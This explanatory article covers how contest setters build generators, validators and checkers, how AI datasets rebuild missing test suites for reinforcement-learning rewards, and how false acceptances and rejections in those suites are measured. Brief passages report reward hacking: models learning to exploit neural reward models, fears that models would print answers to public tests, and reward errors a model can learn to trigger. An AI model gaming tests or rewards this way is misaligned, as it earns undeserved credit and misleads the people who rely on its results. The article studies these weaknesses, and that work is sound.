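# Test generators, input validators and checkers in competitive programming data

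## How programming contests judge solutions, and why AI training borrowed the method

In competitive programming, people have a limited time to write programs that solve set problems. A server called the judge automatically runs each program on inputs the contestants have not seen and checks its output. Such contests date from the 1970s. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) reports that almost 60,000 students from more than 3,000 universities enter the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) each year, and that Codeforces, a website that holds weekly contests, has over 500,000 active users.

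If the hidden inputs are too easy, wrong programs pass, and if they break the problem's rules, correct programs can fail. Problem setters therefore write programs to create and check the tests. A generator produces inputs, a validator confirms that an input obeys the rules in the problem statement, and a checker decides whether an output is correct. AI researchers now train language models on the same problems, usually without the setters' tests, so they have had to write their own generators, validators and checkers.

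### A problem and its parts

A contest problem has a written statement that specifies the task and the exact format of input and output. It also has constraints on the input, time and memory limits, and a few sample tests that contestants can see. Hidden tests determine the result. A test is one input with its expected output, and a problem's test suite consists of all its tests and the checker.

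The following problem is a standard exercise, and *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of it as its illustration. The numbers here are typical.

> The first line holds two integers n and m (1 ≤ n ≤ 200,000, 0 ≤ m ≤ 200,000). Each of the next m lines holds two integers u and v, for an edge from vertex u to vertex v. The graph has no cycles. Print the n vertices in an order in which every edge points forward. If there are several such orders, print any of them. Time limit: 2 seconds. Memory limit: 256 megabytes.

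If the vertices are university courses, and an edge from 1 to 2 means that course 1 is a prerequisite for course 2, the program has to print a possible order in which to take the courses, called a topological order. With four vertices and the edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→4 and 3→4, vertex 1 must come first and vertex 4 last. Vertices 2 and 3 can go in either order, so 1 2 3 4 and 1 3 2 4 are both right. With no edges, any order is right, so n vertices have n! right answers, or 3,628,800 for ten vertices.

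A contestant's program must handle every input the constraints allow and can ignore any they rule out, so it doesn't need to handle cycles in this problem. ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025) guarantee that every test respects the stated format and bounds. The bounds on size matter just as much, because an experienced contestant can use them to work out how fast the algorithm has to be.

### How the judge reaches a verdict

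Contest platforms all judge submissions in much the same way, which Kattis, another such platform, describes on its help page *How judging is done*. The judge compiles the submission and runs it on the first test. If the program runs too long, crashes or uses too much memory, judging stops with the matching verdict. If it finishes, the judge checks the output. Judging also stops if the output is wrong. If it is right, the judge starts the program afresh on the next test. A submission is "accepted" only if it passes every test.

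| Verdict | What happened | A program for the ordering problem that earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Right output within the limits on every test | Keeps a count of unprinted predecessors for each vertex, and prints a vertex when its count reaches zero |
| Wrong answer | The program finished, but its output was wrong | Prints 1, 2, …, n whatever the edges |
| Time limit exceeded | The program ran too long on some test | Rescans all the edges before printing each vertex, up to 40 billion steps |
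| Memory limit exceeded | The program used too much memory on some test | Stores one bit for every pair of vertices, 5 gigabytes in all |
| Runtime error | The program crashed | Reserves room for 1,000 vertices and crashes on a larger graph |

On the four-vertex graph above, every edge runs from a smaller number to a larger one, so the program that prints 1, 2, …, n outputs 1 2 3 4 and passes. It would fail a test with an edge from 2 to 1. If every edge in the hidden graphs also happened to run from a smaller number to a larger one, the judge would accept this program even though it ignores the edges. Kattis explains "accepted" to mean that the program solved the problem "as far as we could tell".

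Each of the other verdicts reflects only the first failure. The judge does not check the output of a program it has cut off, so a program that gets "time limit exceeded" may also give wrong answers, and one that gets "wrong answer" may also be too slow. The time limit applies to each test separately. In Kattis' example, with a two-second limit, a program that takes 1.94, 1.28 and 1.74 seconds on three tests is within the limit, but one that takes 0.01, 2.04 and 0.74 seconds is not, although its total is lower.

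Judging rules vary by platform. ICPC's judges accept differences in spacing but not misspellings or stray debugging output. In interactive problems, the submission exchanges messages with a judge program (an interactor) that can choose its next message to expose a mistake. On Codeforces, according to the contest rules its founder posted as MikeMirzayanov, a submission faces only a small set of "pretests" during the contest and the main test set afterwards. Before the main tests, contestants who have locked in their own solution to a problem can read rivals' code for it and try to break it with a legal input, an attempt called a hack.

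Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalize this process in *RefineRL*. A problem is a triple (x, T_pub, T_pri) of a statement, public tests and private tests. An execution function f runs the code on the k-th private input and returns an output, ô_k = f(code, i_k). A judgment function g compares that output with the stored output o_k and returns a verdict, j_k = g(ô_k, o_k). The code solves the problem if and only if j_k is "accepted" for every k. This definition fits most problems, but not quite the ordering problem. Given only the output 1 3 2 4 and the stored answer 1 2 3 4, no function can determine whether the output is right, because that depends on the edges. A checker for such a problem must also read the input.

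### A reward made of tests

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to the same question, and a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, contains a simple version of the arithmetic. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question and gave answer i an "advantage" of

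$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where r_i is its reward and std is the standard deviation. Suppose the question is a contest problem, and 4 of the 16 programs pass and earn 1 while 12 fail and earn 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which this example leaves out.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. Now let one wrong program slip past a weak test suite. Five programs earn 1, and the wrong one gets exactly the same push as the four right ones, about +1.48. If instead a faulty test makes all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

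The usual reward for code appears as a formula in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026). For a program C and tests made of inputs I_i and expected outputs O_i,

$$R(C, \mathcal{T}^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{Exec}(C, I_i) = O_i \text{ for every } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The star marks the assumption that the test suite is ideal. Wang and colleagues use rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but the advantages are the same because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference.

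There is less agreement on whether the reward should be all-or-nothing. Together AI, which worked on the coding model DeepCoder, rejected partial credit of K/N for passing K tests out of N. It worried that the model would learn to print the answers to the public tests or to pass only the simple cases. The program that prints 1, 2, …, n would indeed earn some reward regularly under such a rule. In the reinforcement learning experiments in *PaCoRe* (2026), however, a reward based on the share of tests passed did significantly better than a binary one. This may be because partial credit gives the model some signal on problems where every attempt fails. Both kinds of reward are calculated from the same tests, so errors in the tests cause errors in either one.

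Contest problems suit this method because they are hard enough to require real reasoning, and a machine can score attempts without human help. For open-ended requests, such as advice or essays, DeepSeek had to train neural networks to do the scoring. It did not use these networks for reasoning tasks because it had observed that models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. Contest problems are also plentiful. Wang and colleagues roughly estimate that more than 100,000 programming problems have publicly available statements and correct solutions.

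### The missing tests

He, Choi and colleagues (2025) concluded in *HARDTESTGEN* that the human-written tests for most problems are proprietary and impossible to obtain. Codeforces shows tests on its result pages after a contest, but Li and colleagues, who scraped them for AlphaCode, found that it cuts off any test longer than about 400 characters. For the ordering problem, 400 characters can hold about sixty edges with two-digit vertex numbers. A scraper can therefore recover only the small tests in full, and loses the large inputs that catch slow programs.

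One way around this would be to submit the model's programs to the original platforms. He and colleagues did so to measure the quality of their own tests, but ruled it out as a source of rewards because it takes far too long. This is plausible given the scale of training. R1-Zero, the first-stage DeepSeek model, trained on 512 answers per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, though only some were code.

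Some official tests are available, however. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, has released its tests in the past, and the USA Computing Olympiad publishes its own. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), an environment that tests whether models can turn problem statements into formal specifications, includes all the official Codeforces tests for its 581 problems. These collections are small compared with the tens of thousands of problems used for training.

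### From APPS to the rebuilt datasets

In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) built the first large collection of this kind, using whatever tests they could find. It has 10,000 problems from Codeforces, Kattis, AtCoder and Codewars, with 131,777 tests. The evaluation half averages 21.2 tests per problem, which leaves only about five per problem for the training half. Some problems have just two. The team checked by hand 12 programs that had passed two-test problems, and 8 were wrong.

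DeepMind released CodeContests in 2022 with AlphaCode, its system for writing contest programs. The training set has 13,328 problems, with an average of 14.8 hidden tests recovered from the platforms and 79.1 more that Li and colleagues made by altering existing inputs. It also includes hundreds of human submissions per problem, labeled correct or incorrect. DeepMind trained AlphaCode on these submissions and used the tests mainly to grade it. Researchers later used the labels to measure how often a test suite gives the wrong verdict.

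*TACO* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2023) expanded the pool to 26,443 problems and used GPT-4 to write new test inputs. The team ran 30 correct programs on each input and kept it only if the outputs were consistent. They aimed for at least 200 tests per problem, but they report an average of 202.3 in the evaluation set and only 51.6 in the training set, the part that matters for rewards. Only 29.5% of the problems came from fresh web crawling, and the rest were already in APPS, CodeContests or both.

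In 2025 several groups concluded that the existing tests needed replacing. Wang and colleagues, at ByteDance and Peking University, kept 11,690 of the CodeContests problems, excluding interactive ones, and discarded all their tests. In the new version, CodeContests+, a language model writes a generator and a validator for each problem, and a checker for problems with several correct answers. HardTests, by He and colleagues, uses a similar method for 26,600 problems from 13 platforms and lists rStar-Coder, HF-Codeforces and Klear-CodeTest as parallel efforts.

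The rebuilding has continued in 2026, often starting from the 2025 work. *CodeContests-O* (2026) ran known right and wrong submissions against the tests and used the results to revise the generators. *CodeHacker* (2026) took 2,000 problems from CodeContests+ and refined the validators and checkers before measuring anything. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) argues that the tests in CodeContests+ are too much alike and replaces them with RobustTests, a more varied set of about 200 per problem. The problems have changed much less than the tests, so a model that trains on contest code in 2026 still works largely through old Codeforces and AtCoder problems.

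### Four questions for a replacement suite

He et al. write that making tests is difficult because the inputs must be legal, the coverage thorough and the expected outputs correct. Judging a solution's output is a fourth difficulty, which they handle with a separate function. The ordering problem shows how each of these can go wrong.

1. Is the input legal? A careless generator may produce a graph with a cycle. No right answer exists for it, and a correct program may print too few vertices or crash, because its author trusted the statement.

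2. Does the suite catch mistakes? It needs an edge from a larger number to a smaller one, to stop the program that prints 1, 2, …, n. It also needs a graph big enough to stop the program that rescans every edge.

3. Is the expected answer right? Suppose the task were to print the smallest order, comparing vertex by vertex from the start. For three vertices and the single edge 1→2, the answer is 1 2 3. A common method that handles vertices first come, first served prints 1 3 2, a valid order but not the smallest. If the dataset's trusted program made this slip, the suite would fail every correct submission.

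4. Is the output judged fairly? With 1 2 3 4 as the stored answer to the original problem, a plain text comparison rejects 1 3 2 4, though both are right. On a large graph with few edges, a correct program has almost no chance of printing the one order that the dataset happens to have stored.

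## How contest setters prepare and test a problem

Contest setters face the same four questions, and a new problem has no official tests to copy. They write several programs with overlapping jobs and run them against each other. If the reference solution has a bug, a solution by someone else will probably give a different answer. If the tests are too easy, a program the setter designed to fail will pass them.

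### From idea to contest

*Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set* (Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICPC judges prepare problems. The judges collect ideas, drop those that are unoriginal, too easy or too hard, and develop several more problems than they need in case one turns out to be unsuitable. Each problem has a "boss" who is responsible for its statement, test data and programs. The other judges read the statement and write their own solutions. The author should not tell them the intended method at first, because a judge who knows it could easily repeat the author's mistakes.

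*How to prepare a programming contest*, a blog post by a setter who has prepared 15 to 20 problems, describes much the same steps on Codeforces. Once the tests and programs exist, 5 to 15 people of varying skill solve the problem without knowing the answer. Sometimes one of them finds a simpler method than the author's, or gets a wrong program past every test. Codeforces tolerates weak tests discovered after a contest, but if the author's own solution turns out to be wrong, it declares the contest "unrated", so the results don't affect ratings.

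A finished problem contains more than its statement and tests. For the ordering problem, a setter might have:

| Part | For the ordering problem |
|---|---|
| Statement | The text, the constraints and the samples |
| Validator | Rejects a test with a number out of range, a stray space or a cycle |
| Generators and a script | Programs that build graphs of different shapes, and the list of commands that runs them |
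| Reference solution | Counts unprinted predecessors, in C++ |
| Further correct solutions | The same method in Python, and a depth-first search in Java |
| Wrong and slow solutions, each with the verdict it must get | Prints 1, 2, …, n: "wrong answer". Rescans every edge: "time limit exceeded" |
| Checker | Confirms that each vertex appears once and every edge points forward |
| Limits | 2 seconds, 256 megabytes |

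Verhoeff and colleagues also ask for a short explanation of the solution to publish after the contest. They want correct solutions that stay within the limits in at least two of three language families (C and C++, Java and Kotlin, Python 3). They don't promise that every problem is solvable in every language.

The script is usually short. Mirjalali, Mohtashami and colleagues (2019), in *TPS (Task Preparation System)*, describe the tool that they built for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. It reads a text file in which each line names a generator and its parameters. In that style, a first script for the ordering problem could be:

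```
manual 01.in
dag 10 15 1
dag 200000 200000 2
```

The first line uses a file the setter typed by hand, here the four-vertex sample. The second runs a generator called `dag` to make a graph with 10 vertices and 15 edges, using 1 as the random seed. The third makes a graph of the largest size.

### Running every solution on every test

A preparation system can now run every solution on every test and compare the verdicts with the labels. Suppose that `dag` always draws its edges from a smaller number to a larger one, which is the easiest way to avoid a cycle. The results would be:

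| Solution | Label | Sample | 10 vertices | 200,000 vertices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Rescans every edge | time limit exceeded | accepted | accepted | time limit exceeded |
| Prints 1, 2, …, n | wrong answer | accepted | accepted | accepted |

The results of the first two solutions match their labels. The third should have failed at least one test but passed them all, so the system flags it. The setter can then change `dag` to shuffle the vertex numbers after drawing the edges, and the third solution will almost certainly fail the large test.

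If a solution labeled "accepted" gets "wrong answer", the solution, the reference solution or the checker has a bug. If the Python solution is expected to pass but runs out of time, the limit is too tight for Python or the program is slower than its author thought.

The comparison has to be automatic because setters change things late. Mareš and Skýpala (2025), in *Pisek*, a paper on the preparation system behind the Czech national olympiad, write that errors are especially likely when setters make hurried last-minute changes. With a new generator, setters can unknowingly remove the only test that caught a particular mistake, and rerunning the whole table reveals this.

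However, the table covers only the mistakes that somebody thought to write down. Verhoeff and colleagues ask setters to write the slow solutions they want to rule out and make sure these fail even when cleverly coded. They warn that unintended solutions can be surprisingly good, and that a program can pass by guessing when a problem's output has little variety. A program that answers yes or no at random passes one test half the time but ten tests only about once in a thousand tries, so such problems need many separate test files.

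Setters can also search for mistakes nobody anticipated. *IOI Project Report on Improving TPS (Task Preparation System)* (Mirjalali and Behjati, 2024) describes the `stress` command in TPS, which runs a solution on one random test after another. It records the generator command for each test the solution fails, and the setter can paste that command into the script.

### testlib

Many setters write their generators, validators, checkers and interactors with testlib, a single-file C++ library. It began in 2005 as a port of a Pascal library, testlib.pas. According to MikeMirzayanov, setters use it for the IOI, the All-Russian olympiad, ICPC regional contests and all Codeforces rounds.

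In a validator, testlib reads its input strictly. The first line of the ordering problem needs four calls:

```
inf.readInt(1, 200000, "n");
inf.readSpace();
inf.readInt(0, 200000, "m");
inf.readEoln();
```

These accept "4 4" followed by a line break. They reject a second space between the numbers, a space at the end of the line, a leading zero, or a value of n outside its range. Extra spaces matter because a Python solution that splits the line at each single space would find an empty string where it expected a number, and crash, although a C++ solution would skip them. When a checker reads a submission's output, testlib skips extra spaces.

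Generators need random numbers that anyone can reproduce. The random functions in the C++ standard library can give different results with different compilers, and many programmers seed them from the clock. Testlib has its own random number generator and takes the seed from the command line. The command `dag 10 15 1` therefore produces the same file on any machine, and `dag 10 15 2` almost certainly produces a different one. A setter can store the generators and the script instead of the large test files and rebuild a test years later.

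Testlib also comes with standard checkers for common kinds of output. `wcmp` compares the submission's output with the stored answer token by token, where a token is a run of characters without spaces. `rcmp6` accepts real numbers with an absolute or relative error of up to 10⁻⁶, and `yesno` ignores capitalization. All of them compare an output with a stored answer, so the ordering problem needs a custom checker. Testlib gives a checker the input, the submission's output and the reference solution's answer as separate files. A checker's "fail" verdict means that the judges made a mistake, for example because a contestant found a better answer than theirs.

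### Polygon

Polygon is Codeforces' website for preparing problems. MikeMirzayanov began work on it in autumn 2008, when setters shared files through version control and followed unspoken naming rules, such as adding `_slow` or `_tl` to the name of a slow solution. MikeMirzayanov reports that setters prepared more than 50,000 problems on Polygon in 2023, counting only those that reached a finished package.

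Polygon labels each solution with a tag instead of a file name suffix. Codeforces lists tags for the main solution and for accepted, wrong, slow and crashing ones. Some tags allow either of two results, such as "time limit exceeded or accepted" for a solution close to the limit. When a setter builds a package with the "verify" option, Polygon runs all solutions on all tests to check that the results match the tags.

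Codeforces requires a validator for every problem because even experienced setters let illegal tests through, as happened at the 2007 ICPC World Finals. Polygon produces the sample outputs by running the reference solution, so they can't go out of date. It also runs each generator several times, a second apart, and compares the results to catch generators seeded from the clock.

Two later warnings also rely on the validator. The validator's testlib call for n includes the variable's name and bounds, so Polygon can check whether any test reaches those bounds. If no test of the ordering problem has n = 200,000, Polygon warns the setter. The other warning appears when the bounds in the validator differ from those in the statement. MikeMirzayanov added it after such a mismatch affected a few contestants in a real round. It covers only simple constant bounds, so the setter still has to check that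 the validator enforces conditions such as "the graph has no cycles".

The validator and checker can have bugs too, so setters write tests for them. A validator test is an input marked valid or invalid, such as a graph with a cycle marked invalid. A checker test consists of an input, an output, an answer and the expected verdict. Polygon warns about problems without such tests.

Language models also help with this work. MikeMirzayanov announced features that use OpenAI's GPT to correct problem statements and translate solutions into other programming languages, and Codeforces now documents AI review comments on validators and checkers. These features review or translate what a person wrote, whereas in the 2025 datasets a language model writes the validator.

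### The ICPC and Kattis package format

The ICPC uses a package format developed by Kattis, which specifies how to arrange a problem's files so that different judging systems can read them. The newest version in Kattis' *Changelog* (2025) is 2025-09, but adoption is slow. Kattis' *Problem Package Format Specification* advises setters of official ICPC contests to use only a subset of the old "legacy" version unless they check with their technical staff, and the ICPC guidelines of June 2026 still link to that subset. Kattis' checking program, `verifyproblem`, had only begun to support a 2023 draft of the format when Kattis described the program. ICPC packages are therefore likely to use the legacy version.

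Kattis calls validators "input validators" and checkers "output validators". The legacy version of Kattis' *Problem Package Format* requires at least a settings file, a statement, one secret test, one accepted solution and one input validator. A checker is optional because the format provides a default one, which compares tokens and can allow for rounding errors.

The judging system runs every input validator on every test and rejects the test if any validator fails. Validators and checkers report results through exit codes, the numbers programs return to the operating system when they stop. A validator returns 42 if the test is valid. A checker returns 42 if the output is right and 43 if it is wrong. Kattis' draft *Problem Package Format* (2023) explains that the format avoids 0 and 1 because programs normally end with 0 and a crashed Java program ends with 1. If a checker returns anything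 other than 42 or 43, the judging system must report the malfunction to the contest staff. A training pipeline that treated every code except 42 as "wrong answer" would mark a correct program wrong whenever the checker crashed.

The draft also lets a package include deliberately bad data, as does the 2025-09 version. At least one validator must reject each invalid input. The checker must reject each invalid output but accept the stored answer to the same test. In the ordering problem, an invalid output could be an order that lists vertex 1 twice. Mareš and Skýpala's tool Pisek automates part of this work by running a custom checker on many randomly altered copies of the sample outputs, which they say often crashes checkers that read their input carelessly.

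Solutions go into folders named after the verdict they must get, and at least one must be in `accepted`. In the legacy version, a program in `wrong_answer` must never crash or run too slowly, but the 2023 draft only requires a wrong answer on at least one test and allows other kinds of failure on other tests. The draft also has a `rejected` folder for programs that fail for any reason. The 2025-09 layout, described in Kattis' *Directory structure*, also includes a `brute_force` folder and a place for generators.

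### Partial credit at the IOI

ICPC and Codeforces problems are normally scored all-or-nothing, while the IOI gives points for partial solutions. An ICPC team that solves a problem gets a 20-minute penalty for each earlier rejected attempt at it, except attempts that did not compile.

It does so through subtasks, which are versions of the problem with tighter constraints. A subtask has its own group of tests and its own points, and a contestant earns the points by passing every test in the group. If subtask s is worth p_s points and v_t is 1 for a test t that the program passes and 0 for one it fails, the score is

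$$\text{score} = \sum_{s} p_s \cdot \min_{t \in s} v_t.$$

Some tasks also allow values of v_t between 0 and 1, for answers that are legal but not the best possible.

An IOI version of the ordering problem could offer 40 points for graphs with at most 1,000 vertices and 1,000 edges, and 60 for the full limits. Each subtask could have five tests, two of them with every edge running from a lower-numbered vertex to a higher-numbered one. The program that rescans every edge needs about a million steps on a small graph, so it passes the first subtask, fails the second and scores 40. The program that prints 1, 2, …, n fails three tests in each subtask and scores 0. If each test counted separately, the correct but slow program would pass five of the ten tests, and the one that ignores the edges would pass four.

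Subtasks are relevant to the dispute over partial rewards in training. They reduce the risk that worried Together AI, because they award points only for solving a whole class of inputs, and they still give some signal to a model that can't find the fastest method.

Subtasks make more work for the setter, who must validate each one separately. A graph with 200,000 vertices in the first subtask, for example, would make the programs that the subtask is meant to reward fail. In TPS the setter records the verdict that each solution should get on each subtask, and the web interface highlights any result that differs. When subtasks build on one another, Mareš and Skýpala also require each subtask to have a reference solution that passes it and the subtasks it builds on but fails all the others. In the example, the slow program does this for the first subtask and the reference solution does it for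 the second. Without the slow program, the setter would have no evidence that the two subtasks measure different things.

The IOI also differs in how it runs programs. Under IOI 2025's *Contest Rules*, time and memory limits are generous, for example double what the expected solution needs, whereas ICPC judges set the time limit between the running times of their slowest acceptable solution and their fastest unacceptable one. An IOI contestant's program exchanges data with the judges' program, called a grader, through function calls instead of reading the input itself. IOI 2025's *Grading Environment* lists reading from standard input as a protocol violation.

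### What a scraped problem loses

A scraper can collect the statement, limits, samples, beginnings of the hidden tests, and contestants' submissions with their verdicts from a Codeforces problem. The validator, generators, script and setter's solutions remain on Polygon, where only users with permission for that problem can access them. If the problem needs its own checker, that usually stays on Polygon too.

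Dataset builders can partly replace a setter's labeled solutions with the human submissions in CodeContests, running them against new tests as a setter would. These programs contain mistakes that people really make, which is an advantage over ones that a setter invents. But their labels come from the official tests, so a wrong program that passed those tests is labeled "correct". Popular problems also have many wrong submissions, while hard ones may have few. Dataset builders have also tended to drop the setters' habit of rerunning everything after each change, though CodeContests-O brought back a version of it.

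A Polygon package records the type of processor for which the setter chose the time limit, MikeMirzayanov notes, but a scraper collects only the limit itself, such as "2 seconds". On slower or busier machines, the same limit can reject a correct program. Scrapers also miss notes on individual tests. Kattis' format has room for a description of what each test is meant to catch, and without one, people trimming a large suite cannot tell which tests are redundant.

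More of the setters' material is available for olympiad problems. The IOI, for example, offers the test cases, subtasks and solutions of its 2017 contest for download. However, most IOI solutions won't run without the grader in a dataset built around standard input and output.

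## False acceptances and false rejections: measuring a test suite

Dataset builders who write new tests for an old problem can run them on the labeled human submissions in CodeContests and count how often the suite's verdict matches the label. This treats the test suite as a classifier, a procedure that sorts programs into correct and wrong ones. There are four possible results:

| | Suite accepts it | Suite rejects it |
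|---|---|---|
| Correct program | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), a false rejection |
| Wrong program | False positive (FP), a false acceptance | True negative (TN) |

A program that is too slow counts as wrong, as it does for a judge. Three ratios summarize the counts:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{TNR} = \frac{TN}{TN + FP} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

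The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct programs the suite accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong programs it rejects. Neither means much alone, because a suite with no tests has a TPR of 100% and a suite with a test that no program can pass has a TNR of 100%. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, which in training is the share of rewarded programs that are correct.

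### One quantity, several names

Researchers have given these ratios a confusing number of names:

| Quantity | Names |
|---|---|
| Share of correct programs accepted | TPR, recall, fidelity, 1 − false negative rate |
| Share of wrong programs rejected | TNR, discriminability, 1 − false positive rate |
| Share of accepted programs that are correct | Precision |
| Share of all programs whose verdict matches the label | Consistency, accuracy |

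Wang and colleagues report TPR and TNR, which *CodeContests-O* also calls fidelity and discriminability. He and colleagues use precision and recall. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report the two error rates and consistency in *AutoCode*, which describes a system in which language models write contest problems and tests.

The "false positive rate" in the AlphaCode paper is a share of the accepted programs, so it can't be compared with Zhou and colleagues' false positive rate, which is a share of the wrong programs. Li and colleagues took 50 problems that a small version of their model had solved according to the tests, and read one accepted program for each. They found that 4% were wrong and 46% were either wrong or too slow, which corresponds to a precision of 96% if speed doesn't matter and 54% if it does.

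### The same suite with a strong and a weak model

Zhou and colleagues tested several suites on 195,988 human submissions, half of them correct, to 7,538 problems. The CodeContests tests accepted 7.7% of the wrong programs and rejected 46.3% of the correct ones. AutoCode's own tests accepted 3.7% of the wrong programs and rejected 14.1% of the correct ones. Rounded, the error rates are 8% and 46% for the CodeContests tests (suite A) and 4% and 14% for AutoCode's (suite B).

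Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 100 are correct. Suite A accepts 54 of the correct programs and 72 of the 900 wrong ones, so only 54 of the 126 programs it accepts are correct. The table compares this with suite B, and with a stronger model that gets half of its programs right.

| | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| **100 of 1,000 programs correct** | | |
| Correct programs accepted | 54 | 86 |
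| Wrong programs accepted | 72 | 36 |
| Precision | 43% | 70% |
| **500 of 1,000 programs correct** | | |
| Correct programs accepted | 270 | 430 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 40 | 20 |
| Precision | 87% | 96% |

The suites have the same error rates in both halves of the table. The weaker model simply writes more wrong programs, so more of them slip through, and there are fewer correct ones to outnumber them. If π is the share of correct programs, then

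$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - \pi)(1 - \text{TNR})}.$$

When π is 1%, as it might be on a hard problem, precision falls to 6% for suite A and 18% for suite B. A suite that looks good on a balanced sample of human submissions can therefore give mostly undeserved rewards on the problems a model finds hardest.

Consistency also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect programs. When 100 of the 1,000 programs are correct, suite A's verdicts match the labels for 882 programs, or 88%, while a suite that rejected every program would score 90%.

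He and colleagues found the same pattern with real models. They had three models write ten programs for each of 1,253 problems, and judged the programs with the CodeContests tests or, for AtCoder problems, with tests they made by the same method. Average precision was 52% for a model with 7 billion parameters, 62% for one with 14 billion and 85% for GPT-4o, while recall stayed between 86% and 90%. On the hardest problems, precision was 11% for the smallest model and 58% for GPT-4o.

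The share of correct programs is probably only part of the explanation. He and colleagues suggest that weaker programmers are more likely to write programs that give right answers too slowly, which small tests don't catch. Running out of time accounted for 30.0% of the models' wrong programs and 14.9% of the human ones. The false acceptance rate therefore also depends on whose programs are tested, and a team that measures it on human submissions may underestimate it for a model.

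The Youden index, J = TPR − (1 − TNR), doesn't depend on the mix of correct and wrong programs. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, a correct program earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns 1 − TNR, so J is the difference between their average rewards. It is 0.46 for suite A, 0.82 for suite B, and 1 for a perfect suite. Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of reward errors, that J scales the training signal when errors are random. They also find that errors a model can learn to trigger do more damage than random ones.

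### Why adding tests can make a suite worse

A program must pass every test, so each extra test is another chance to catch a bug and, if the test may be faulty, another chance to reject a correct program. Suppose each test independently has a 1% chance of failing a correct program and a 2% chance of catching a particular bug. With N tests, the correct program passes with probability 0.99^N and the bug goes undetected with probability 0.98^N.

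| Tests | Correct program accepted | Buggy program accepted | Difference (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.09 |
| 25 | 78% | 60% | 0.17 |
| 69 | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 0.23 |
| 200 | 13% | 2% | 0.12 |

At 100 tests the suite catches the bug 87% of the time, but it also rejects 63% of correct programs. J is highest at 69 tests and falls as more are added. It falls only because each test has a 1% chance of failing a correct program. If that chance were zero, the second column would stay at 100% and more tests could only help. This is why contest setters, who validate every input, can use large suites.

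Real tests are far from independent. CodeContests+ comes in several sizes, made by running the same generator commands with more random seeds. *CodeContests-O* evaluated these versions on the human submissions. Going from about 25 tests per problem to about 97 raised TNR from 86.0% to 89.4% and lowered TPR from 85.7% to 83.8%. If the formula for independent tests applied to these averages, TNR would have risen above 99.9% and TPR would have dropped to about 55%.

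False rejections are not independent because one fault can affect every correct program at once. If a suite for the ordering problem compares each program's output, as text, with a single stored answer, nearly every correct program fails the first large test, so the next 99 tests add few false rejections. Suites for other problems have no such fault, and correct programs pass them however many tests they contain.

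False acceptances cluster too. For example, the program that prints 1, 2, …, n passes any number of tests from the first version of the `dag` generator. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared random inputs with inputs chosen by an AI coding agent on a set of known wrong programs. The first random input did better than the first agent input, with a normalized coverage of 0.65 against 0.32. But random inputs soon found few new bugs, and late in the sequence each agent input added about six times as much coverage as each random one.

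The chance that a wrong program passes varies widely across problems. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes the false acceptances in suites used for training as persistent and specific to each task, unlike random noise. When a model attempts such a problem again, the tests miss the same errors.

### The CodeContests measurement

Wang and colleagues measured the rates for each problem separately, because an average over the whole dataset would have hidden differences between problems. They sampled up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions for each CodeContests problem and kept the 10,166 problems that had at least 10 of each, which gave 1.72 million submissions. Each submission ran on about 200 tests on average, so the study took more than 300 million program runs, on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores.

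In the original CodeContests, more than 4,000 problems, about 40% of those measured, had a TPR of at most 0.1 and a TNR of at least 0.9. The TNR is high only because their test suites reject almost every program. Wang and colleagues call such problems practically impossible to solve and unusable for training. Most attempts would receive no reward whether right or wrong, and a correct program that did receive one might have been lucky, for example by printing its output in the one order that the dataset had stored.

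They found two main causes of false rejections in CodeContests. The dataset contains many illegal inputs, on which correct programs crash or print meaningless output, and it has no custom checkers for problems with several right answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling from language models, had already reported both faults on a much smaller scale. It found that 35 of the 122 test-set problems with Python 3 solutions had "correct" solutions that failed the tests.

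Wang and colleagues then kept only problems with a TPR and a TNR of at least 0.9 for their own reinforcement learning experiments. They published both rates for every problem so that others could choose different thresholds. Almost twice as many problems passed this filter with the largest version of their new tests as with the original tests.

The filter removes the broken problems, but 0.9 is a fairly lenient standard for training. A suite exactly at the threshold, judging 1,000 programs of which 100 are correct, would accept 90 correct programs and 90 wrong ones. The estimates can also be rough. If a problem has only 10 correct submissions, a suite whose real TPR is 0.8 has a 38% chance of passing the TPR half of the filter.

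### Different measurements of the same tests

Several teams have since measured the original CodeContests tests on human submissions, and they disagree widely:

| Measured by | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 53.7% | 92.3% | 7,538 problems that also appear in other datasets |
| *CodeContests-O* | 85.2% | 81.5% | Left out "correct" programs that failed the public tests |
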